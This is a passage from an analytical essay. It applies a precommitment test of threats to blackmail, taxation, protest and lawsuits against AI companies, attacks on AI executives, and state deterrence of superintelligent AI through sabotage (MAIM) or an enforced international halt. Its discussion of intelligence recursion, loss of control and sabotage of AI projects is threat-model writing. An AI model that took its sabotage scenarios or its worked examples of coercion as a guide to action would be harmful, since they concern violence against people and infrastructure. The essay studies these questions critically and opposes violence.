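This partly explains the puzzle, because although each act may be harmless on its own, the blackmailer proposes to reveal the secret only because the target wants to keep it. White gives the example of a man who threatens to destroy the only copy of his own book manuscript unless a woman goes out with him. He has every right to destroy it, but he would do so only to put pressure on her.

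The explanation doesn't cover everything people call blackmail. A photographer might have embarrassing pictures of a woman that a newspaper will buy for $6,000, and might offer them to her for $8,000. If she refuses, he will sell them to the newspaper, so a commitment to refuse wouldn't protect her. Under the precommitment test, his demand isn't a threat, but many people would call him a blackmailer. They may object that he invaded her privacy, or that he is making money from her fear.

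The test also picks out some demands that the law permits. In a case that White cites, a prosecutor offered a man named Hayes five years in prison if he pleaded guilty to forgery, and said he would otherwise charge him under a habitual-criminal law that carried a life sentence. The Supreme Court allowed this because the prosecutor was entitled to bring the second charge. But if the prosecutor would not have brought it against a defendant he knew would never plead guilty, he was using it much as a blackmailer uses a secret.

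One way to separate the two is to ask what claim each has to the thing demanded. The public has some claim to see a forger convicted, but Abigail has no claim to keep Burt from applying for a job. On this view, blackmail is wrong because the blackmailer threatens a harm that is worth doing only as leverage, and does so to get something she has no claim to. This would also count against strikers, who give up their own wages to put pressure on an employer, unless they have a claim to fair pay. The view also doesn't excuse a prosecutor who asks for a life sentence to get five years, because a claim to something doesn't justify every means of getting it.

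### Are laws threats?

Reichberg and Syse count laws as threats in a broad sense, because the state backs them with force. They also cite Thomas Aquinas, who held that the law coerces only the wicked, since good people would do what it requires anyway. If a threat is coercive only when it involves wronging its target, then laws that are just don't coerce even thieves, because thieves have no right to go unpunished. Anderson objects that the state is still using its power over people to change what they do, and he thinks it should have to justify this even when its laws are good.

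In Yudkowsky's fiction, the government of an invented world called dath ilan goes further and makes no threats. It imposes only the penalties it has reason to impose once someone has broken the law. For example, the government can exile a murderer because this makes everyone else safer, whether or not it discourages other murderers. The people of dath ilan dislike threats. They also expect ideally rational people to ignore threats, and think it foolish to build a civilisation that would stop working if everyone became more rational.

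One objection is that discouraging others is also a reason to punish. Suppose that jailing a tax evader costs the state 5 and keeps ten other people paying 10 each. The state gains 95, so the rule seems to allow the penalty. But an extortionist who smashes one window to keep the rest of the street paying has the same kind of reason, so the rule would allow that too. For the rule to exclude much, the state must ignore any benefit that comes from other people giving in, and ask whether the penalty would be worth imposing if everyone were known to ignore penalties. Exiling a murderer would still be worthwhile under that condition, but jailing a tax evader would not.

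#### A tax

The result of the precommitment test for a tax depends on who commits. Suppose each taxpayer owes 10, and that imprisoning someone leaves the prisoner 50 worse off and the state 5 worse off. The tax pays for services such as national defence, which are worth 15 to each person and which the state can't withhold from those who don't pay.

| Who commits to refusing | Complying (C) | Known refusal (R) | Result |
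|---|---|---|---|
| One taxpayer, whom the state lets off | 5 | 15 | Threat |
| One taxpayer, whom the state jails so that others keep paying | 5 | -35 | Not a threat |
| All taxpayers together | 5 | 0 | Not a threat |
| All taxpayers together, if the services are worth only 4 to each | -6 | 0 | Threat |

A lone taxpayer is usually in the second row. The state has a reputation to protect, so announcing that he will never pay only gets him jailed. If everyone refused to pay, the state would gain nothing by jailing them, but there would be no services, and each taxpayer would lose the 5 they had been gaining.

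One way to tell taxation from banditry is to ask whether the people who pay would do better if they could all commit to refusing. Bandits' victims would, because bandits take 10 and provide nothing. A tax is different only if people get more from it than they pay. Since people value services differently, the same tax can be a good bargain for most of them and a threat to the rest. For example, a pacifist who places no value on defence and is taxed 10 to fund it loses the full 10.

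#### A prison sentence

Now suppose that obeying the law against theft leaves a would-be thief 10 worse off, because he gives up what he would have stolen. Prison again leaves him 50 worse off and the state 5 worse off. He visibly commits to stealing whatever the penalty. If locking him up prevents other thefts that would do more than 5 worth of harm, the state will do it anyway. In that case his commitment gets him -50, and the law is a warning.

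But the state may also lock people up for longer than this would justify. Perhaps the first three years of a thief's ten-year sentence prevent enough theft to be worth imposing, and the other seven are meant only to frighten him. Those seven years are a threat, because the state would have no reason to impose them on a thief it knew would ignore them. If they are meant to frighten other people, the state still has a reason to impose them on him, and would-be thieves could remove that reason only by committing as a group to ignore the threat.

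The extra seven years are not necessarily unjust. Thieves would be better off if they could make the public give up on deterring them, but it doesn't follow that the public should. The state also doesn't have to worry much about such commitments at present, because most thieves have no way to bind themselves, and a penalty can be worth having even if a fair number of people ignore it.

### Punishing someone after a threat has failed

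Finkelstein raises a different objection, that punishing one person to deter others uses him as an example. She thinks a liberal state must be able to justify violence against each person in his own case. Her hardest example is a rule that once allowed police officers, and even ordinary citizens, to shoot any suspected felon who ignored a warning to stop. The Supreme Court later limited this to officers with good reason to think the suspect was dangerous. Killing someone whom the law still presumes innocent is an excessive way to stop him from fleeing. Yet many people think an officer may threaten to shoot, and may sometimes shoot if the suspect keeps running.

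The philosophers Larry Alexander and Warren Quinn argued that if you may threaten someone, you may set a machine to carry out the threat, and if you may do that, you may carry it out yourself. Alexander accepted that a town could then put an automatic machine gun on the courthouse lawn to shoot trespassers, provided that it gave them proper notice. Finkelstein objects that the machine removes the decision that most needs justifying, which is whether to carry out the threat after it has failed.

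Finkelstein's own solution starts with what it is rational to do. Suppose that keeping Burt from applying is worth $1,000 to Abigail and that telling his wife would cost Abigail $300. Her threat lowers the chance that he will apply from 80 to 60 percent, which is worth $200 to her. There is a 60 percent chance that she will have to carry it out, so its expected cost is $180, and in advance the threat looks worthwhile. Finkelstein's stricter test compares the $200 with the full $300, because that is what Abigail will lose if she has to carry out the threat. By this test, she should neither make the threat nor carry it out.

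In the running example, where the threatener would get nothing without a threat, the stricter test requires a chance of compliance above one half instead of one third. Finkelstein applies the same test to moral wrongs. The officer must weigh the increased chance of stopping the suspect against the full wrong of shooting him, without discounting that wrong because the suspect might have stopped. Shooting trespassers fails the test because keeping people off a lawn is worth so little. Shooting a dangerous suspect might pass if the warning had been likely to work.

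The weak point is that once the suspect has ignored the warning, nobody will ever benefit from the chance that he might have obeyed it. Finkelstein replies that a chance can be a benefit in itself, as when someone gives you a lottery ticket that doesn't win. That may be enough reason to keep a burdensome promise, but it seems a poor reason to kill someone. She admits that her account builds on Gauthier's view of rational plans and won't persuade anyone who rejects it, and that moral drawbacks are hard to measure.

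She also suggests that agreement might justify such practices. A painter who badly needs work might promise a customer $300 for every day he is late. Courts often refuse to enforce penalties that exceed the customer's real loss, but without this one the customer might not hire him, and both would be worse off. Members of a society might likewise accept a rule that lets the police threaten to shoot fleeing suspects, because it makes everyone safer and each person can avoid being shot by stopping. This argument is more convincing for the painter, who actually agreed. The people the police chase most often, including innocent people who panic, might not have accepted the rule.

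### Predictable and unpredictable force

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which argues for an enforced international ban on superintelligent AI, Yudkowsky (2026) is less strict about threats than the government in his fiction. He starts from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. Yudkowsky accepts that law rests on force, but he distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid from force they can't. In a state that works well, you know that nobody will shoot you if you pay your taxes. The force also comes from only a few sources, such as the city and the country, whose rules an ordinary person can learn.

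This distinction matters morally. People who can avoid violence by following known rules can plan their lives, which they can't do if any stranger with a grievance might attack them. The distinction also fits Reichberg and Syse's condition that a threatener must not keep adding demands. But it doesn't separate threats from other uses of force, or just demands from unjust ones. A gang's violence is also predictable and avoidable if the gang collects the same sum every month and never harms anyone who pays. Yudkowsky concedes that laws can meet his standard and still be terribly unjust, as when a peasant has to hand over two thirds of the harvest and gets little in return.

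A commenter on the essay accepts that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denies that states are always more predictable than those who oppose them. The commenter argues that Parliament's use of force against Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because Parliament was upholding rules that the king had broken, not because it was part of the state. States also act capriciously when officials can decide whom to prosecute and for what. Hayes could easily have known that forgery was a crime, but he could hardly have known whether he would be sentenced to five years or life in prison.

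## Threats and lawful pressure in disputes over AI companies

Campaigners, employees, customers and governments try to change what AI companies do, and the companies put pressure on their critics in return. Most of the methods are lawful, but whether something is a threat under the precommitment test doesn't depend on whether it is legal. Most strikes are threats under the test, while an arson attack by someone who only wants the building gone is not a threat.

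The result depends on whether the person applying the pressure would still apply it to a target known to ignore it. The last column of the table shows the result under the stricter rule, which adds the no-interaction baseline.

| Method | Not a threat if the person using it | A threat if the person using it | Target worse off than with no dealings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation | can't accept the work any longer | would rather stay, and leaves only to force a change | No |
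| Strike | would stop work on these terms anyway | wants the job, and stops only to win concessions | No |
| Boycott | no longer wants the product | still wants it, and gives it up only to force a change | No |
| Cancelled contract | has a better use for the money | would keep buying from a supplier that never gave way | No |
| Lawsuit | expects to gain from a judgment | expects to gain only from a settlement | Yes |
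| Whistleblowing | wants the public or a regulator to know | would keep quiet in return for something | Yes |
| Campaign money | wants a different legislator | wants to frighten legislators into changing their votes | Yes |
| Violence | wants to kill or destroy | wants to frighten people into stopping their work | Yes |

### Persuasion and open letters

Suppose a campaigner points out a flaw that will cost a company 20 if it does nothing and 10 to fix. A company that had committed to ignoring campaigners would lose 20 instead of 10, so the campaigner isn't threatening it. An open letter that gives reasons isn't a threat either, for the same reason.

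A letter signed by a company's staff may also show how many of them are ready to leave. That is useful information if they would leave anyway, but if they would leave only to punish a refusal, the letter is a threat, even if it is polite.

### Taking away labour, custom or contracts

Suppose a researcher values her job at 10 and working on a project she objects to at −15. She will leave unless the company drops the project, even if it has committed to ignoring her, so when she says "drop it or I'm going", she is giving a warning. If she valued working on the project at −4, she would stay if she knew the company would not give in. The same words would then be a threat, and her employer has to guess which of the two she is making.

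Strikers usually want to keep their jobs and give up wages only to win concessions, so their employer would do better if it had visibly committed never to give way. Yet few people think this makes strikes wrong. The no-interaction baseline helps explain why, because an employer whose staff walk out is left in roughly the position it would have been in if they had never joined. This explanation is weaker when the company relies on the other side. If a supplier turned away other customers to serve a large one, losing that customer may leave it worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other.

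The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over the terms for military use of the company's models raises the same issue. A customer that needs different terms will go elsewhere whatever the supplier says, so it is giving a warning when it says it will leave. If it would rather accept the existing terms than do without the product, it is making a threat, but only to stop buying.

A government has powers over a company that an ordinary customer lacks. It could threaten to damage a supplier's business with other customers, which would leave the supplier worse off than if the government had never bought anything. It might have a reason to do such damage even to a supplier that would never give way, for instance if it honestly thought the supplier unsafe or wanted to make an example of it. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm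 with strong ties to President Trump, after the dispute.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Suppose suing would cost a claimant 5, defending the case would cost a company 6, and the claimant offers to settle for 4. If a court would award 8 on average, the claimant gains 3 by suing and will sue even a company that never settles. The claimant is therefore giving a warning, and a company that refuses the offer would lose 14 instead of 4. If a court would award only 2 on average, the claimant would lose 3 by suing and wouldn't sue a company known to fight every case. The claimant is then making a threat, and a company without that reputation might still pay the 4 because it would lose 8 in court.

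The hardest case to classify is a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence or testify. According to Platformer, OpenAI sent a sheriff to deliver one to the home of a nonprofit advocate who supported SB 53, a California measure that requires AI companies to be more open about what they do. OpenAI was looking into whether Elon Musk, who has sued the company, was directing or influencing nonprofits.

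The subpoena's demand for documents isn't a threat under the test, because a court can enforce it against someone who refuses. But Platformer lists the subpoena among the ways OpenAI has fought regulation, which suggests a second, unspoken demand that the advocate stop campaigning. If OpenAI wanted evidence about Musk, it would have served the same papers on an advocate who was certain to keep campaigning, but if it wanted to make advocacy frightening or expensive, it would have had no reason to serve that advocate unless others were watching.

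Platformer's criticism rests on an inference about motive, which sending a sheriff doesn't prove. The contents of a subpoena are better evidence. The first motive would explain questions about Musk's money more easily than questions about the campaign for the bill.

OpenAI's critics have used subpoenas too. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes how a member of Stop AI's defence team served one on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre in November 2025. Stop AI, a protest group that wants a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligent AI, presumably wanted his testimony and the publicity. It could get both even if he never changed his mind.

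### Whistleblowing

An employee who finds that her company has hidden a safety failure might report it whatever the company does next. Or she might give the company a month to fix the problem and say that she will otherwise go to a regulator. If she intends to go because the public is in danger, this is a warning, and the company is better off hearing it.

An employee who threatens to disclose information about her company, but would keep quiet in return for a promotion, is blackmailing it. The company would gain by committing never to buy anyone's silence. If she owes the public the information, her offer is also objectionable when judged against a moral baseline (what she ought to do), because she has no right to trade her silence for a promotion.

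### Campaign money

Leading the Future, a network of political fundraising groups, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* The network's backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It says it will support candidates who favour its "pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who don't.

Suppose defeating a legislator costs a donor 5. If the replacement would be worth 8 to the donor, the donor will spend the money even against a legislator who is certain to ignore it. If the replacement would be worth only 2, the spending makes sense only if it changes how somebody votes. A single legislator may not be able to prevent the spending by committing to ignore it, because the donor might still want to defeat her as a warning to others. If enough legislators made the same commitment, the donor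 would have no reason to spend the money on a warning.

A large fund probably replaces some opponents and frightens others, and a legislator who gets a call from the fund won't know which the caller intends.

### Hunger strikes and blockades

In 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic's headquarters, taking only vitamins and electrolytes. Another activist, Michael Trazzi, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. UnHerd reports that neither company responded, although the protests received press coverage.

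Hunger strikers mainly harm themselves, and press a company through its conscience or reputation. If they wanted only to influence the company, they would have no reason to start once they knew its policy was to stay silent. But Trazzi told Transformer that the way to pressure a company is to get immediate attention and come back every day. Strikers who also want to reach the public may go ahead whatever the company's policy is.

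A blockade needn't be a threat, because it can stop work directly. Someone who wants to prevent a day's work gains from it even if the company will never change course. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* mentions that police arrested protesters in February 2025 for locking the front doors of an OpenAI office. Such a blockade is still illegal, and it leaves the company worse off than if the protesters had stayed away.

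### The lockdown at OpenAI's offices

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its staff in San Francisco to stay inside. According to WIRED, an internal message said that a man previously associated with Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Just before 11 that morning, somebody had called the police about a man allegedly making threats nearby. A police radio recording included an allegation that he might have bought weapons to use at other OpenAI sites. A senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff that there was no sign of an active threat.

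Stop AI named the man as Sam Kirchner, its other co-founder. In a public statement, the group said he had assaulted a member who refused him access to funds and had made remarks renouncing nonviolence. It had expelled him, told the police and alerted security staff at the major AI companies. It also said it knew of no specific threat. Goldman reports a more serious allegation, that callers told the police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

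None of these accounts mentions a demand. If the allegations are true and he wanted to kill people whatever OpenAI did, he resembled the willing killer, and the company couldn't have deterred him by committing to refuse. It could only protect its staff, which it did by keeping them indoors and telling them to remove their badges when they left.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco and set an exterior gate alight. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack, and say that less than an hour later he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. According to KVIA, an FBI complaint alleges that he tried to break the doors with a chair and threatened to kill anyone inside. Police say he was carrying more incendiary materials and a document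 calling for the killing of AI executives and their investors.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges that include attempted murder and attempted arson. He faces 19 years to life if convicted of the state charges, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces two federal charges, with maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years. His public defender says he was having a mental health crisis and did not want to harm anyone. She called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

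Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that in June the police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might have been an accomplice. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyer said the defence wasn't seeking that for now. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. In California, a judge decides at that stage whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

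The state charges also include attempted criminal threats, but the law defines "threat" more broadly than the precommitment test does. If the document reflects the attacker's aims, he meant to kill people who build AI, and a commitment by Altman to ignore him would have made no difference. But an attacker who hoped to scare other executives into no longer building AI would be threatening them.

A shooting in Indianapolis a few days earlier comes closer to the definition. Someone fired 13 rounds at the home of a city councillor who had supported a data centre project, and left a note reading "no data centers". If the attacker wanted to change how councillors vote, shooting at the home of one whose vote was certain would only have made sense as a way to frighten the others.

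### Would violence stop AI?

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that unlawful violence couldn't prevent the disaster he fears, however sure someone is that it is coming. He compares such a person to a parent whose child has terminal cancer. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, whether the parent is 10 percent or 99.9 percent sure of the diagnosis.

His main reason is that everyone in the industry is replaceable. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, Google would dismiss him and appoint someone else. If a company collapsed, its competitors would buy the chips it had planned to use. If one researcher never made a discovery, another would make it a few months later. A dangerous system could come from a data centre in any country, so driving the industry out of one city would not protect its residents.

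This also makes threats less worthwhile. Suppose the company in the running example gives in, but its competitors do 99 percent of the work it abandons. The threatener's gain falls from 10 to 0.1, and the threat is no longer worth making once the chance of refusal reaches about 2 percent, instead of two thirds.

Yudkowsky accepts that stopping some research would gain a little time, though he thinks shutting down 5 percent of it would gain less than 5 percent more time. He considers this worthless unless something else prevents the disaster. Someone who thought researchers were about to find a way to make AI safe might value the delay more.

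The argument from replaceability also applies to lawful local action. Yudkowsky himself says that keeping data centres out of one state won't stop AI. But a lawful campaign can help build support for an international ban, while violence makes one less likely. Attacks would give opponents a way to discredit the whole movement and governments an excuse to restrict protest. They might also lead governments to treat AI as a security matter, which would make public oversight and international agreements harder.

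The attack on Altman's home had some of these effects on a small scale. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, was flying to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. When she landed, journalists wanted to ask her about the firebombing.

Yudkowsky also cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements reach their goals more often than violent ones. The best-known research, by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers movements seeking independence or a change of regime, and its results may not carry over to a campaign to regulate an industry. But such a campaign relies on persuading legislators and voters, so frightening them would probably hurt it even more.

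### Do warnings of extinction invite violence?

Critics of the movement blame its message. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young and anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, suggests this might happen because people who think the end is near may tolerate more risk and see extreme acts as justified. She compares this with the apocalyptic beliefs of the Islamic State and some white supremacists. She also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity.

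The writings attributed to Moreno-Gama fit this account. According to *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* (Ticong, 2026), he called AI development "a race to the grave". A few months before the attack, he wrote that it was "close to midnight" and time to act.

But this is one defendant, whose lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. Many people have heard the same warnings and attacked nobody. To estimate the warnings' effect on violence, one would need to know how many of those who turned violent would have done so over another cause.

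If warnings of extinction are to blame, AI executives share the responsibility. Abrams criticises their language too. As Platformer points out, Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In 2023, he and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

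Yudkowsky answers that a claim doesn't become false because somebody could use it to justify violence. That is correct, but a true warning can still be dangerous to give. People who warn that AI could kill everyone have a reason to also explain why attacking a company wouldn't help.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks that dismissing today's critics could also make things worse by feeding the same resentment the Luddites felt. He told Goldman that these nineteenth-century English textile workers, who opposed new machinery, turned to violence after others ignored their concerns.

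### Written rules against threats

Several organisations have written rules against violence or threats. PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, forbids threats and deliberate intimidation in its own spaces. Its *Code of Conduct* also treats publishing someone's private information as a way of threatening them. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and is PauseAI's largest funder, took the same position the same day in its *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

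PauseAI US, a separate organisation, goes further and requires its volunteers to sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. It checks protesters' signs and rejects some, such as those that show blood. After the lockdown at OpenAI, it described its purpose as delivering "a moral message, never a threat". Elmore says she expelled Stop AI's future founders because they wanted to break the law. Stop AI also calls itself nonviolent, but it has accepted civil disobedience.

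Such rules have some practical value. If a group is known never to threaten anyone, a company can consider its demands without worrying that agreeing to them will encourage threats. The group can also discipline its members, as Stop AI did when it expelled Kirchner and told the police about him.

But an organisation's rules bind only the people in it. Moreno-Gama posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years, and the group says that none contained an explicit call to violence. He also joined Stop AI's public forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. According to Stop AI, he stopped posting there when he heard that it would. If prosecutors are right, the rule didn't prevent the attack.

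### Hard leverage as ordinary politics

These rules mostly forbid violence and intimidation. None clearly forbids boycotts or strikes, which often count as threats under the precommitment test. Many people would say this is right, because politics has always involved imposing consequences on opponents who refuse. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes encouragement from the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined public pressure with lobbying lawmakers.

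Some activists would also break the law without hurting anyone. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer about Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, and the group itself said it had failed. But based on its research, Social Change Lab credits the group with drawing attention to the issue, which helped more moderate groups win changes in policy. Rogers added that a confrontational wing can damage a movement, especially if its members turn to violence.

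A vote can be used as a threat. Suppose a voter prefers her representative to the challenger on every issue, including AI, but says she will vote for the challenger unless the representative supports a particular bill. This is a threat in the strict sense, because she would gain nothing by it if the representative were certain to refuse. A rule against all such threats would forbid her from saying this, and few people would accept that rule.

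A rule against violence alone would instead allow too much, since a company could overwhelm a small nonprofit with legal demands made only to silence criticism. The no-interaction baseline suggests a position between the two. People may withdraw their own work, business or votes to get what they want, but they need a better justification for inflicting a harm, even a lawful one, that they would have no reason to inflict if they knew the target would ignore it. A claimant with a strong case against a company has that justification, because the company owes the money. A donor who spends millions against a legislator only to frighten her colleagues would have more trouble justifying it.

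## States that threaten to stop each other's AI projects

An attack on one company or executive wouldn't stop AI, because others would carry on the work. Governments can do more, since they can disable whole data centres, including those in other countries. Two proposals rely on this ability. In one, rival states deter each other from building superintelligent AI by being ready to sabotage any attempt. In the other, states agree to halt dangerous development and, as a last resort, use force against anyone who continues.

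### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The first proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a kind of deterrence that may soon exist anyway, not advocating attacks on other countries' facilities. But the paper is also partly advice, because it suggests how to make this deterrence stable.

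In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning. A state that alone had superintelligent AI could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, and might find a way to escape nuclear retaliation. Its rivals couldn't trust it not to use that power against them, and even its allies would worry that it might lose control of the system. Other states would therefore watch its projects and sabotage any that seemed to threaten their survival, and a state that expects this has less reason to try to be the only one with superintelligent AI.

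The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. The response could escalate, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes as the possible methods. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss in advance what would provoke each step, but they think small early attacks could also show a rival that it has crossed a line.

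This assumes that states can observe and disrupt each other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja think they currently can, because most AI companies have lax security, the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A country could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would slow its AI development.

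### Is the sabotage a threat or a warning?

Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it is self-defence, and that the state trying to dominate everyone else is the coercive one. They also point out that MAIM works by preemption, whereas nuclear deterrence works by retaliation. Sabotage may still remove the danger, while retaliation comes only after the attack it was meant to prevent.

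The threatener in the running example gains nothing by carrying out its threat, but a saboteur may gain a lot, which matters for the precommitment test. Suppose a rival threatens to attack a leading state's AI project unless the state stops it. Stopping would leave the leading state 10 worse off, and an attack would leave it 50 worse off. If the project succeeded and the leading state used it to dominate the rival, the rival would lose 100. For now, assume that an attack always ends the project.

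| Chance of domination, as the rival sees it | Rival's expected loss if it does nothing | Rival's loss if it attacks | Complying (C) | Known refusal (R) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 | 5 (cyberattack) | -10 | -50 | Warning |
| 2% | 2 | 5 (cyberattack) | -10 | 0 | Threat |
| 25% | 25 | 40 (missiles) | -10 | 0 | Threat |

In the first row, the rival would rather lose 5 than 25, so it attacks even if the leading state has visibly committed to carrying on. In the second, the rival would attack only to keep its word, so the leading state would do better by committing to ignore the threat. Apart from keeping its word, the rival has reason to attack only if the chance of domination is above 5 percent, or above 10 percent if cyberattacks worked only half the time.

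The third row shows what happens if the leading state protects its project so well that only missiles could stop it. The rival fears the project as much as before, but it would rather live with the danger than risk a war by firing missiles. Its demand is now a threat, and it has to commit itself to carrying out that threat to make the demand credible. This gives the leading state a reason to commit itself first, which brings back the contest in which both sides may commit and end up in conflict. *Against racing to AGI* similarly objects that MAIM would become dangerously unstable if it relied on missiles alone.

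Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects in ways that others might see as a drastic escalation. But Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security would have to be strong enough to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for governments to watch and sabotage one another's projects. They leave open whether projects will have security at that level.

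The test doesn't settle which side is the aggressor. Compared with a world in which the two states had never had any dealings, sabotage makes the leading state worse off, but the leading state's AI project also exposes its rival to a danger it would not otherwise have faced. Rehman and his colleagues start the comparison just before the sabotage, while Hendrycks and Khoja start it before the project.

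#### Whether the other side can tell

The leading state may not know which row of the table applies, because a frightened rival and a bluffing one will both say that they regard the project as a threat to their survival. If the leading state commits to carrying on, it loses 50 when the rival is frightened enough to attack anyway and nothing when the rival is bluffing. It would lose 10 by complying, so it does better by committing if it thinks the chance that the rival is sincere is below one in five.

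If the leading state guesses wrong, the rival attacks, even though the rival was only giving a warning and the leading state would have stopped if it had believed that. If the rival gave up a similar project of its own, that would be better evidence than its words that it fears losing control of such systems. But a state that fears being dominated has good reason to keep its own project going, so continuing isn't evidence that it is bluffing about that fear.

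#### Would sabotage deter anyone?

Rehman and his colleagues also argue that a state loses about as much by stopping a project as by having it sabotaged, since it loses the project either way. In the example, the leading state would then lose 10 whether it complied or was sabotaged. If it had a one-in-five chance of escaping sabotage, it would lose only 8 on average by carrying on, so it would not comply.

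The rival could deter the other state's AI project by threatening to do more damage than is needed to end it. The rival doesn't need the extra damage for its own safety, so this is a threat in the strict sense, even if announcing the sabotage alone would be a warning. The extra damage is like the part of a thief's prison sentence that a state adds only to frighten him.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less dangerous methods if rivals reserved their most severe sabotage for an intelligence recursion. These benefits come from slowing the state down rather than deterring it.

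#### Mistakes and surprises

Other critics doubt that states would act at the right time. Peter Wildeford and a co-author note that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, which makes a decisive lead for either less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, worries that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could help states set earlier limits.

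Rehman's group fears that a state with poor intelligence might attack too soon, and Jason Ross Arnold fears that a sudden advance might take states by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is only partly convincing. Any race would create some temptation to attack, but states that had prepared to sabotage one another would find it easier to act on a false alarm. The agreed inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend would reduce this risk, but rivals would have to cooperate to set them up.

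Nobody has much evidence about whether states would attack each other's AI projects. Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, expect a high risk of war if states threaten to sabotage each other, and a low risk under an internationally agreed halt. That comparison assumes states have already agreed to the halt, and getting them to agree is the hard part.

### A halt backed by force

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition and initially make up the governing council. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple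 of years.

The draft would ban training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Coalition governments would track down existing AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.

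They would also ban some research. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a project that once needed 10,000 chips would need about 41 and would be much harder for inspectors to find.

The coalition would start with export controls, diplomacy and economic sanctions against states that stay outside it or break its rules. Scher and colleagues would then allow countries to use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Yudkowsky is more explicit in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, where he imagines that North Korea steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He says other states should tell North Korea to shut it down or they will destroy it with conventional weapons, "out of terror for our lives and the lives of our children". He rules out using nuclear weapons first but would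 accept some risk that North Korea would use its own.

He wants states to announce this policy as plainly as possible because he thinks many wars began when one side failed to predict that another would fight. On one historical view, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he read Britain's diplomatic messages himself and took their politeness for weakness.

#### The test applied to an airstrike

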